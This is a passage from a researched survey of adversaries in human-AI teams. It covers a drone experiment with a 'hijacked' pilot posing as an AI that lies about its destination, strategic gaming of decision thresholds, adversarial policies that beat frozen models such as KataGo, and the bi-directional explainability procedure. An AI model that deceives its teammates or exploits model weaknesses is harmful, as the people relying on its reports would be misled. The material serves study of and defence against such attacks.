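All four models date from early 2025 or before, and the 2026 version apparently tests the same ones. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) used somewhat newer models, such as GPT-4.1 and o3, but to spot the lying assistant in the records rather than to divide points. How well current models would allocate influence under this attack is therefore still unknown. The accuracy problem affects these results too, because fixed weights would also have produced a lower score once the assistant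 was wrong more often.

### The hijacked pilot

Trivia teams could recover from each lie and learn from it, but in many jobs an attacker needs only one successful lie. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019) describe an experiment with that kind of attack in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*.

Three team members flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. A navigator supplied the flight plan, a pilot controlled altitude and speed, and a photographer adjusted the camera and told the others whether each picture was good. They communicated only by text. The navigator and photographer were students who believed the pilot was an AI. The pilot was actually a trained experimenter in another room who imitated an AI by using a restricted vocabulary.

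Each team flew ten missions of 40 minutes, split into two sessions a week or two apart. From the second mission on, the researchers introduced problems that the team had to solve within a time limit:

- In an automation failure, information disappeared from a display or was wrong.
- In an autonomy failure, the pilot misunderstood its teammates or failed to anticipate what they needed.
- In the attack, near the end of the last mission, the hijacked pilot flew the aircraft to a site known to be dangerous while claiming to be going somewhere else.

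Teams handled the hijack poorly, and worse than the other two problems. Demir, McNeese and Cooke do not report how many teams recovered from it. They count 20 teams in the study, while Demir, McNeese and colleagues, in *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, count 22 for what appears to be the same experiment.

The evidence on what set successful teams apart comes largely from a comparison of two teams. One overcame every problem in the last mission, including the hijack, and its members sent more messages during each problem. The other talked a lot during the automation failure and solved it, but talked less during the other two problems. Its navigator sent nothing during the autonomy failure, and its photographer may not have noticed the hijack.

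The researchers also measured how repetitive each team's communication was. They recorded which members sent a message in each minute and calculated the share of recurring patterns that formed longer repeated sequences. This measure, called determinism, is 0% if a sequence never repeats and 100% if it repeats perfectly. It was 48% for the successful team and 54% for the other.

They conclude that flexible teams handle failures better, but at one point they call the successful team's communication the more rigid of the two, which contradicts their own figures. A gap of six percentage points between two teams is also weak evidence. Talking more may have helped a team discover the hijack, or the team may have talked more because it had already noticed something wrong.

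The hijack happened once per team, at the end of the last mission, which had 20 targets instead of the usual 11 to 13. Tired and busy students might have missed an accidental navigation error then too. Demir and colleagues left the hijack out of their analysis because it occurred only once.

Their results for the autonomy failures may help explain why the hijack was so hard to catch. Teams handled these failures worse than display failures. Demir and colleagues suggest that a teammate's odd behaviour is less obvious than a blank screen, takes longer to recognise, or goes unchallenged because people trust the AI more than themselves. Over the ten missions, teams overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the autonomy failures. By the time of the hijack, they had seen the pilot make many unintentional errors and could easily have taken its false report for another.

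An earlier experiment in the series suggests that the label "AI" also affects how a team works. Ten teams believed their pilot was synthetic, and ten knew it was a person. In both groups, the pilot was really another participant who could write normally. The teams that thought their pilot was an AI liked it more and made more suggestions to it, but they planned less and were slower or less successful at photographing targets. A team that plans less has fewer shared expectations to check the pilot's reports against, so a false destination would be harder to spot.

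## People who exploit what the model has learned

The lying assistant in the trivia experiment exploited a model of its teammates. People can also exploit the team's own model without tampering with it, if they know or can guess what it has learned. An insider who supplies the model's inputs can report whatever produces the recommendation they want. An opponent can create situations that the model handles badly, even when its inputs accurately record what the opponent did.

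### Exaggerating to pass a threshold

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe the insider's problem as a game between a jury and a contestant. The jury publishes a classifier *f*, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The contestant has true features *x* and chooses which features *x*′ to present, at a cost *c*(*x*, *x*′). The best choice for the contestant maximises

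*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′).

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 on this scale, so a rejected contestant changes their features only if that costs less than 2. The jury wants its decisions to match contestants' true features.

Hardt and colleagues open with the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, which predicts success at school. Parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books. They reserve the word "gaming" for methods that break no rules, but the same reasoning covers a false report if the risk of getting caught is weighed against the benefit.

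Suppose a hospital's decision-support system recommends transfer to a specialist unit when a patient's reported severity score is at least 7. A doctor has a patient whose true score is 5.5. A transfer recommendation gives the doctor 1 unit of benefit, and each point of exaggeration subtracts 0.4. Reporting a 7 subtracts 0.6 and leaves a net benefit of 0.4, so the doctor gains by exaggerating. If the hospital raises the threshold to 8, the doctor would have to add 2.5 points, which would cancel the whole benefit. But the system would also no longer recommend transfer for a patient whose doctor honestly reports a 7.

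At these prices, a doctor will add anything up to, but not including, 2.5 points.

| Threshold | True scores approved if every doctor is honest | True scores approved if every doctor exaggerates when it pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 7 and above | Above 4.5 |
| 8 | 8 and above | Above 5.5 |
| 9.5 | 9.5 and above | Above 7 |

The last row shows the remedy that Hardt and colleagues propose. The jury sets the threshold so high that only contestants who really qualify find it worthwhile to reach it. Their algorithm finds that threshold from labelled examples:

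1. Reduce each example to a single number, such as the severity score, that measures how costly its features are to attain.
2. For each possible threshold, assume that everyone who can profitably reach it will do so, and count the wrong decisions.
3. Choose the threshold with the fewest.

This works when each set of features has a price that doesn't depend on where the contestant started, as with books. When costs can take any form, finding even a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was somewhat wrong.

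### When a higher threshold does more harm

The remedy works only if qualified contestants also inflate their scores. If the threshold is 9.5, a doctor whose patient has a true score of 8 must exaggerate to get the right decision, and a doctor who reports the true score loses the place.

Suppose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and a share *q* of doctors exaggerate whenever it pays. For a threshold *t* between 7 and 9.5, the share of wrong decisions is

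[*q*(9.5 − *t*) + (1 − *q*)(*t* − 7)]/10.

The first term counts unqualified patients who get in because their doctors exaggerate, and the second counts qualified patients whose doctors' honest scores fall below the threshold. If 30% of doctors exaggerate, a threshold of 7 gives 7.5% wrong decisions and a threshold of 9.5 gives 17.5%. Raising the threshold reduces errors only when more than half of doctors exaggerate.

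In real life, the share of doctors who exaggerate could be much smaller. Scientific American describes experiments in which people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. When they reported the numbers themselves, only about 5% were dishonest. If 5% of doctors exaggerated, the old threshold would produce 1.25% wrong decisions and the higher one almost 24%. But a doctor who believes that a transfer will save a patient has a stronger motive than someone rolling dice for a bonus, so the share could also be larger. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) argues for replacing the model's perfectly rational contestant with a more realistic one.

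Even if every doctor exaggerates, the higher threshold burdens qualified patients. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines the social burden as the average cost that qualified people must bear to get the right decision. In the hospital example, this burden is zero at the old threshold and about 0.42 at a threshold of 9.5, or about two-fifths of the value of approval.

A person with the final say can approve an honest case that the system refuses, but only with information from outside the form, because a true 7 looks the same on the form as a 5.5 exaggerated to 7. A colleague who examines the patient could tell the two apart. This check fails if the doctor who filled in the form also makes the final decision, and the recommendation then mostly helps the doctor justify that decision to others.

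### Evidence that people try it

Organisations often keep their decision rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy works for long, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from past decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) likewise assumes that people who can't see a rule will still try to game it. For example, loan applicants may open or close accounts to improve their credit scores.

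*Strategic Information Disclosure to Classification Algorithms* (Hagenbach and Salas, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose which facts about themselves to disclose to an algorithm that predicted another of their characteristics. Their goal was to make its predictions inaccurate. The algorithm was a Naive Bayes classifier, which treats each disclosed fact as a separate clue and combines them. Learning how it worked helped participants notice correlations they would otherwise have missed.

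The best strategy depended on whether a participant's combination of characteristics was common. For instance, if most nurses in the training data are women, a male nurse who truthfully discloses his job makes the algorithm more likely to guess his gender wrong. An insider could mislead a decision-support system the same way, by choosing which true facts to enter, and a check for false statements would not detect it.

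In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018) model people's incentives to manipulate a decision rule and adjust the rule in advance, so that it should stay accurate even when everyone knows it. They tested this in a large field experiment in Kenya, which makes their work more relevant to real decisions than a laboratory game. Both experiments, however, examined how people respond to an algorithm, rather than to a person who takes advice from one. They don't show how often hospital or bank staff game the systems they work with.

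### Opponents trained against a frozen model

An attacker outside the team usually can't edit the model's inputs directly, but in a shared environment the attacker's behaviour is part of those inputs. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can exploit a model through this behaviour alone. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an attacker trains an adversarial policy to make a particular opponent, the victim, perform badly.

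The attacker trains against a frozen victim, a model that no longer learns. The victim's reactions are then part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for actions that lead to a win. The attacker has to play many games against the victim but doesn't need to see its weights. Freezing is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it.

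Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a humanoid runner has to cross a line while another humanoid tries to block it. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while one trained to exploit the runner won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner, which received the positions of the blocker's joints as input, lost its balance. Training this blocker took less than 3% of the time used to train the runner.

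A blocker that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result. To test whether the runner failed because of what it saw, the researchers gave it a fixed, typical position instead of the blocker's real one. This "masked" runner won 99% of games against the adversary, but it lost to the normal blocker 78% of the time, more often than it had before masking.

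The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where a player who falls loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. It won 88% of games against one victim but only 62% and 45% against two others, worse than normal opponents did. It also did poorly when the wrestlers had simpler, four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the opponent controls more of the numbers they observe.

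Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%. Training only against the adversary made the runner worse against a normal blocker, but training against both opponents avoided most of this loss. The researchers then repeated the attack on the retrained runners and found new adversaries that won at least as often as the first. These adversaries physically tripped the runner, which suggests that the retraining had at least stopped the original trick from working.

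### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

One possible explanation was that these robots weren't very good. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

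The adversary also searched ahead. On the opponent's turns in simulated games, it used a copy of KataGo's network to find what KataGo would play. It could therefore compute its opponent's responses directly, while Lu's planner had to estimate how people would respond.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

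They repeated the attack on this patched version and found a more serious flaw. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
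| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but searching 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. For most of a game that KataGo went on to lose, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. That estimate often didn't fall sharply until one move before the capture.

The adversarial program loses to amateur Go players. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since used the method against several other leading programs. An attacker can therefore train a program once, against a model that anyone can download, and teach people to use its method against systems they can't inspect.

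### Attempts to harden KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small fraction of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon won almost no games. After further training against the new version, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One was nine rounds of alternating training, in which the adversary found a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it. The other was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the flaw came from KataGo's architecture. The table shows how often a newly trained adversary won with the ring attack.

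| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more attack positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

They also found a different attack on the December 2023 version, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

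None of the defences stopped new attacks, but they did make attacking harder. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary separately, without access to the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where the undefended KataGo had lost 97%. An attacker with a limited budget might give up at a 4% win rate.

Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist known ones. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. These results cover versions up to May 2024, so they don't show how a current Go program would do.

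The networks seem to have learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general. Each successful adversary changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find all of these variants about equally easy to defend against.

### A traitor among learned agents

In Go, the players have opposite goals, and in principle a perfect strategy exists that no opponent can exploit. In a collaborative task such as driving, where each driver relies on the others to behave sensibly, even the best possible policy may be exploitable. Gleave and colleagues therefore limited their experiments to competitive games.

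Suppose two learned agents can carry a heavy load together for a reward of 10, or one can carry a light load alone for 4. If an agent commits to the heavy load and its partner lets go, it gets −5. If the partner is a traitor who will let go with probability *p*, committing yields 10 − 15*p* on average, which beats carrying the light load when *p* is below 0.4. An agent that follows this rule perfectly still loses 5 whenever it commits and its partner is a traitor. More training can't remove this weakness, because the agent would earn less on average if it refused to cooperate.

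A traitor could also exploit ordinary flaws in what the honest agents have learned. Gleave and colleagues cite earlier work showing that agents can adapt so closely to the ones they train with that they fail against unfamiliar opponents. An attacker with copies of the honest agents could stop them from learning further and train a traitor against them, as the researchers did with the runner. The lying assistant in the trivia experiment was a simpler traitor because it had not trained against the language models whose scores it lowered.

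### People who defend against a learning attacker

In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had people defend a simulated computer network against a program that learned as it played. The network had six nodes that held different amounts of data. In each of 40 rounds, the defender chose one node to protect and the attacker chose one to attack. A node fell only if the attacker chose it and the defender did not.

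The design comes from cognitive hierarchy theory, which ranks players by how many steps ahead they think about each other. The attacker learned which actions brought rewards but did not model the defender. The researchers treated the human as thinking one step further, able to predict the attacker and respond. They showed half of the 80 participants forecasts that combined the attacker's likely choices with the chance of moving between nodes, to test whether help with prediction improved people's choices.

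The forecasts made no reliable difference. People who saw them protected 85.9% of the data by value, compared with 85.3% for those who didn't (*p* = 0.33, 95% interval for the difference −0.6 to 1.9 percentage points). This is weak evidence that forecasts are useless, because the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects and participants chose which version of the task to accept. Skill also has little room to affect the score, since about 86% of the data would survive on average if both sides picked nodes at random (1 − 1/6 × 5/6).

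Aref and colleagues say that the 40-round average mostly reflects rounds in which the attacker chose largely at random. By their own figures, though, it chose at random about 30% of the time overall, falling from 66% in the first ten rounds to 8% in the last ten. Even in the last ten rounds, when the attacker should have been easiest to predict, the forecasts had no reliable effect (*p* = 0.29).

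People's choices in the study were partly predictable. After a successful defence, they protected the same node again 36% of the time when they had forecasts and 27% when they didn't. After a failed defence, they did so 13% of the time with forecasts and 8% without. Random choice would repeat the node 17% of the time. The study's automated defenders showed no comparable pattern.

After a failed defence, an attacker who knew this habit could strike the node the person had just been protecting. That node would be unprotected 87% to 92% of the time, compared with 83% if people chose at random. The advantage is small in this game, and Aref and colleagues did not test an attacker designed to use it. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary exploited the same kind of regularity when it steered people towards one of two squares.

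People with forecasts also finished faster, in 378 seconds on average compared with 460. They may have used the forecasts to think more efficiently, or they may have followed them without much thought. Forecasts that were sometimes wrong would help tell these explanations apart, because people who followed them blindly would protect less data.

### Whether a person would overrule the model in time

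The Go results give some reason for optimism about teams. A competent human would avoid KataGo's losing moves, so a person watching the board could overrule them. Someone who knows about the ring attack can also explain it to a novice in a few minutes, and the explanation covers variants that defeated the retrained networks. A short briefing for the team might therefore protect it better than more training for the model, at least against a known exploit. That limit matters because KataGo had been public for about three years, with many users, before Wang and colleagues published this one.

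The operator would have to act early and without relying on the model's stated confidence. KataGo's estimated chance of winning often falls only one move before the capture, when the game is already lost.

It is also hard to know when to overrule a model that is usually better than its user. Suppose an operator disagrees with the model in 100 ordinary cases, of which the model gets 80 right and the operator 20. An opponent then creates ten more cases in which the model is wrong and the operator is right. Following the model every time leads to 30 errors, and overruling it every time leads to 80. Overruling it only in the opponent's ten cases would reduce the errors to 20, but an operator who cannot recognise those cases does better to follow the model every time.

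A second model that cannot see what the opponent controls could help with this, since the masked runner beat the adversary by ignoring the opponent's body. A team might compare this model's advice with its main model's and look more closely when the two suddenly disagree. Gleave and colleagues did not test this, and the comparison would cause false alarms because the masked model plays worse against normal opponents.

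None of these experiments set an adversary against a person who receives a model's advice and can overrule it. An attacker could train such an adversary as Dezfouli and colleagues did, against a network that imitates people. Here the network would predict when people overrule the model, and the adversary would search for the model's blunders that they are likely to accept. KataGo's adversaries only had to fool the program, so people may spot their tricks more easily than those of an adversary trained against a team.

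## How bi-directional adversarial explainability works

People can overrule a model sensibly only if they still form their own judgements. Bi-directional adversarial explainability is meant to preserve that habit by having the expert decide before seeing the model's answer. *A bi-directional adversarial explainability for decision support* (Goldberg, Pinsky and Galitsky, 2021) gives the fullest account of the procedure.

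### The problems it addresses

The first problem is over-reliance. Goldberg and colleagues expect users to put less effort into checking a model as it improves, even if the model explains its decisions. Requiring a person to approve each decision doesn't help much if that person approves everything.

Over time, people who no longer make decisions also lose the skill and stop feeling responsible for the result. This matters most when new cases drift away from the data the model was fitted to. The model then becomes less accurate, sometimes faster than its developers can retrain it, and the experts who need to notice the decline may no longer be able to.

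Experts have biases too, especially when a reading depends on judgement. A doctor who already suspects flu may record a moderate headache as a strong one. The model then uses the exaggerated symptom to recommend a diagnosis of flu, which looks to the doctor like independent confirmation.

The procedure can end without agreement. *Integrating User Opinion in Decision Support Systems* (Goldberg, Katz and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version that aims for a common decision, or at least for the user to reconsider readings that don't fit their own.

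### The seven steps

The procedure involves an expert, a learned model and an intermediary program. According to Galitsky (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Chatbots*, the intermediary only controls how the expert and the learned model exchange decisions and reasons, and has no model of the subject.

1. The expert enters the data, such as a patient's temperature and symptoms.
2. The expert makes a decision without help.
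3. The expert marks the features that mattered most to that decision.
4. The program checks whether the model would decide differently if the marked readings varied within their measurement error. It doesn't show the expert the model's answer. If the expert's decision survives the check, the program skips the next step.
5. The program asks the expert to reconsider the most suspicious reading. The expert can correct it, change the decision or leave both alone. This happens at most three times.
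6. The program shows the model's decision on the entered data. If it differs from the expert's, the program also shows which features explain the difference.
7. The expert changes the inputs to see how the model responds, then makes the final decision.

The procedure is bi-directional because both the expert's decision and the model's are explained and tested. The expert marks features to explain their decision, and the program later explains the model's decision. The program also varies the readings to test the expert's decision, and the expert asks what-if questions to test the model's.

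Goldberg and colleagues don't show the model's answer as soon as the program finds a disagreement, because the expert might switch to that answer without thinking. They limit the questions to three rounds to avoid putting too much pressure on the expert, though the reason given in the 2019 versions is the length of the exchange.

### An invented flu model

A small invented model makes the calculations easier to follow. It reads a patient's temperature in °F and a headache grade from 0 to 5, and computes

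score = (temperature − 100) + 0.5 × headache grade − 1.5.

The model recommends a diagnosis of flu if the score is positive and a cold otherwise. A physician records a temperature of 100.6 °F and a grade 3 headache, diagnoses flu, and marks both readings as decisive. The score is 0.6 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 0.6, so the model also recommends flu.

An ordinary decision-support system would only report this agreement. But if the thermometer can be off by 0.4 °F and the headache grade by one, the true readings might be 100.2 °F and grade 2. The score would then be −0.3, and the model would recommend cold.

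### The mathematics of the stability check

The published formulas contain misprints, including missing brackets, wrong subscripts and one symbol that stands for two different decisions. The versions below correct them.

Let *v* = (*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) be the readings that the expert enters, *D* the set of possible decisions and *α*_U the expert's decision. The confidence function *f*(*α*, *x*) gives the model's confidence in decision *α* for readings *x*, as a number from 0 to 1. The model's decision is the one with the highest confidence at the entered readings:

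*α*_ml = argmax *f*(*α*, *v*) over all *α* in *D*.

The standard logistic formula can convert the flu model's score into a confidence, with *f*(flu, *x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−score)) and *f*(cold, *x*) = 1 − *f*(flu, *x*). A score of 0.6 gives a confidence of 0.65 for flu and 0.35 for cold.

The error set Ω(*v*) contains every combination of readings that the entered ones could stand for. If feature *i* could really lie anywhere from *v*ᵢ⁻ to *v*ᵢ⁺, then

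Ω(*v*) = {*x* : *v*ᵢ⁻ ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ *v*ᵢ⁺ for marked features, and *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all others}.

These bounds cover the expert's possible bias as well as the instrument's error. The program varies only the marked features because Goldberg and colleagues think bias is most likely in the readings the expert focused on.

The expert's decision is unstable if Ω(*v*) contains some *x* at which the model scores a rival decision *β* higher than the expert's, i.e. *f*(*β*, *x*) > *f*(*α*_U, *x*). The program can search for such an *x* by trying a grid of values.

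| Temperature (°F) | Headache grade | Score | Model's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100.6 | 3 | 0.6 | Flu |
| 100.2 | 3 | 0.2 | Flu |
| 100.6 | 2 | 0.1 | Flu |
| 100.2 | 2 | −0.3 | Cold |

The two errors change the decision only when they occur together, so the program has to vary the readings in combination. The number of model runs this requires grows quickly with the number of marked features. Trying ten values for each of four features takes 10,000 runs, and doing the same for ten features would take ten billion.

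In this simple model, the score alone determines whether a flu diagnosis is stable. The errors can lower the score by at most 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so any flu diagnosis with a score of 0.9 or less is unstable. With a grade 3 headache, the patient needs a temperature above 100.9 °F for the diagnosis to be stable. This is the same calculation as for the attack on a linear classifier, with measurement error in place of the attacker's *ε*.

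### Choosing between rival decisions

With more than two possible decisions, the program may find several rivals. It chooses the one that requires changing the fewest readings. Goldberg, Galitsky and Weisburd illustrate this in *Framework for Interaction Between Expert Users and Machine Learning Systems* with a hiker who thinks she saw a wolf. She enters a length of 110 cm, a height of 70 cm, a speed of 60 km/h and a long tail pointing down.

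The model also classifies the animal as a wolf. Within the hiker's error bounds, its answer would change to coyote if the animal were both shorter and lower, or to dog if the tail were horizontal. Dog needs only one change, so the program asks her about the tail. She now thinks the tail was horizontal and begins to doubt that it was long, but she still believes she saw a wolf.

The check treats every reading within the error bounds as equally possible, which Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In the flu example, if all temperatures and headache grades in the range were equally likely, there would be a 12.5% chance that the model would recommend cold for the true readings. If the physician's headache grade were right 80% of the time and one grade too high 10% of the time, the chance would be under 4%, but the program would still ask its question.

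The width of the error bounds therefore largely determines how often the program interrupts. Almost every decision looks unstable if the bounds are too wide, and the program misses important errors if they are too narrow.

### Comparing readings in different units

To choose the most suspicious reading, the program has to compare changes in different units, such as half a degree of fever and one grade of headache. It places each reading on a common scale based on what experts consider normal. Four cut-points, *b*₁ to *b*₄, divide each feature into five bands. The table shows the general fever scale that Goldberg and colleagues use as an example.

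| Band | Temperature (°F) | Normalised value *N*(*x*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong deviation | Below 95.0 | *x*/*b*₁ |
| Abnormal | 95.0 to 96.8 | 1 + (*x* − *b*₁)/(*b*₂ − *b*₁) |
| Normal | 96.9 to 99.5 | 2 + (*x* − *b*₂)/(*b*₃ − *b*₂) |
| Abnormal | 99.6 to 101.3 | 3 + (*x* − *b*₃)/(*b*₄ − *b*₃) |
| Strong deviation | Above 101.3 | 3 + *x*/*b*₄ |

The small gaps between bands come from rounding to a tenth of a degree. The 2021 paper states that there are four thresholds but uses five. Four are enough for the fever scale and leave no gaps between the bands. The two 2019 versions also print the last formula as 4 + *x*/*b*₄, which would make the value jump from 4 to 5 at the edge of the band.

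Even the corrected formula works badly for extreme readings. A rise from 99.5 °F to 101.3 °F adds 1 to the normalised value, but a further rise to 104 °F adds only about 0.03. In Celsius, the same further rise would add about 0.04, so the result also depends on the unit. A program that looks for the smallest change could treat the difference between a moderate and a very high fever as trivial. Using the distance above *b*₄ instead of the ratio *x*/*b*₄ would avoid this.

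The normal range for a feature depends on the diagnosis. The paper treats a temperature of 100 °F to 102 °F as normal for flu, 99.6 °F to 101.3 °F as normal for a cold, and 96.9 °F to 99.5 °F as normal for an allergy. Experts have to set these ranges for each feature and each diagnosis, which is a lot of work in a field with dozens of each.

### Questioning the expert

Suppose experts set the invented model's flu cut-points at 99, 100, 102 and 104 for temperature and 1, 2, 4 and 5 for headache grade. The program compares the entered readings with the readings at which the model switched its diagnosis to cold.

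| Feature | Entered | Switched to cold | Normalised values | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature (°F) | 100.6 | 100.2 | 2.3 and 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Headache grade | 3 | 2 | 2.5 and 2.0 | 0.5 |

In the 2021 version, the program asks about the marked feature with the largest change, so here it would ask whether the headache was really grade 3. In the 2019 version by Goldberg and colleagues, it asks about every reading that changed, which would include the temperature.

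The question names a reading without giving the model's answer, but it does reveal that the diagnosis is unstable. If only two diagnoses are possible, the physician can then work out the other one. The answer is better hidden when several diagnoses are plausible.

Suppose the physician asks the patient again, learns that the headache is mild and lowers its grade to 1. The score is now 0.6 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.4, and the model recommends a diagnosis of cold. The physician still thinks the patient has flu.

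The papers are inconsistent about what happens next. In their list of steps, an expert who keeps the same decision moves on to the model's explanation, but in their description of the algorithm, any corrected reading leads to another stability check. Another check would give the physician a second question before she sees the model's answer.

This second question requires a different rule, because the model now disagrees with her at the readings she entered. For each feature, the program finds the "typical" value for her diagnosis, which is the one that makes the model most confident in it:

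*v*ᵢᵗʸᵖ = argmax *f*(*α*_U, *v* with *x*ᵢ in place of *v*ᵢ) over all values *x*ᵢ.

It then replaces each reading with its typical value, one at a time, and asks about the feature whose replacement most lowers the model's confidence in its own decision:

*f*(*α*_ml, *v*) − *f*(*α*_ml, *v* with *v*ᵢᵗʸᵖ in place of *v*ᵢ).

The printed version of the typical-value formula leaves out the value that varies, but Galitsky prints the formula correctly. In the wolf example, the typical colour for a wolf is grey, so the program would test how much the model's confidence in "dog" falls if the animal's colour changed from light grey to grey.

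The rule makes sense for colour but is less suitable for temperature. The flu model's confidence in flu rises with temperature, so its "typical" flu temperature is the highest one allowed. Which reading the physician has to defend therefore depends on an arbitrary limit on the form. With a limit of 104 °F, replacing the temperature lowers the model's confidence in cold from 0.60 to 0.05. Replacing the headache grade with 5 lowers it only to 0.17, so the program asks about the temperature. With a limit of 102 °F, replacing the temperature lowers the confidence only to 0.27, so the program asks about the headache instead.

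Suppose she takes the temperature again, gets 100.6 °F and still diagnoses flu. The program can now show her the model's decision.

### Explaining the disagreement

The program has to answer "Why cold and not flu?" rather than only "Why cold?" Goldberg and colleagues consider this the fundamental point of their approach and compare it to differential diagnosis, in which a doctor looks for findings that distinguish one possible disease from another.

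To answer it, the program looks for the smallest change that would make the model agree with the expert. It searches for the readings *z* that minimise

‖*N*(*z*) − *N*(*v*)‖ = √[(*N*(*z*₁) − *N*(*v*₁))² + … + (*N*(*z*ₙ) − *N*(*v*ₙ))²],

subject to *f*(*α*_U, *z*) > *f*(*α*_ml, *z*). The features that differ most between *z* and *v* then form the explanation.

The program needs only the model's outputs to run this search, so it also works on a model whose internal workings nobody can inspect. Goldberg and colleagues propose a simple random search:

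1. Generate random readings around *v* on the normalised scale, with a standard deviation of 1 for each feature.
2. Keep those at which the model slightly prefers the expert's decision. These lie just across the boundary between the two decisions.
3. Choose the one nearest to *v*.
4. Generate more readings around that point and move to any that are nearer to *v* and still just across the boundary. Repeat until the distance stops falling.

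For the physician's patient, either of these changes would make the model recommend flu:

| Change | New score | Normalised distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature from 100.6 to 101.1 °F | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Headache from grade 1 to grade 2 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

The temperature change is the smaller one, so the program would explain that the model recommends cold because the temperature is below 101.1 °F. In a similar example from the 2021 paper, a physician diagnoses flu, then lowers the patient's chest discomfort from strong to mild when the program asks about it. The model's decision is cold, and the program explains that flu would require a higher temperature, such as 101.5 °F.

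The paper is unclear about how the explanation step chooses the most important features. In one place they are those with the largest change, and in another they are those whose normalised value rises by at least 1. The temperature's value rises by only 0.25, so under the second rule the program would have nothing to show the physician. As printed, that rule also ignores falls of any size, presumably because the authors left out the absolute-value signs.

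The paper is also inconsistent about whose diagnosis determines which bands count as normal. Its description of the search uses the model's, but its discussion uses the expert's, as does the example here.

### When a disagreement is only measurement error

Goldberg and colleagues say that if changing the input within measurement error would make the model agree with the expert, the two decisions should count as agreeing. This is sensible because the data cannot distinguish between the two decisions. But the search for the nearest point does not always find such a change.

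In the example, the nearest point requires a temperature rise of 0.5 °F, which is more than the thermometer's error of 0.4 °F, so the disagreement looks real. But one more grade of headache would also make the model recommend flu, and that is within the error for headaches. The search misses this because it measures distance by what is normal for flu, not by how accurately anyone can measure a headache. The program could avoid the mistake by running the stability check on the model's decision as well.

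The nearest point may also describe something impossible, such as an animal with a combination of features that no real animal has. Goldberg and colleagues assume that an expert can specify conditions that exclude such cases.

### The expert's what-if questions

The physician can find out for herself how much the headache matters. She enters grade 2, sees the recommendation change to flu, and realises that the model's decision depends on a distinction that her patient can barely make. She might then keep her diagnosis or order a flu test.

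The hiker gets a similar chance. After she changes the tail to horizontal and of average length, the model's decision becomes dog. She asks what would happen if the tail pointed down after all, and the decision is still dog. It changes to wolf only when she also lowers the speed from 60 to 45 km/h. She now knows that the tail's direction alone does not determine the decision and that she should consider how fast the animal was moving.

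What-if questions are useful only if the expert chooses good ones. An expert who tries only a few changes may never find the one that matters, and the procedure doesn't require them to try any.

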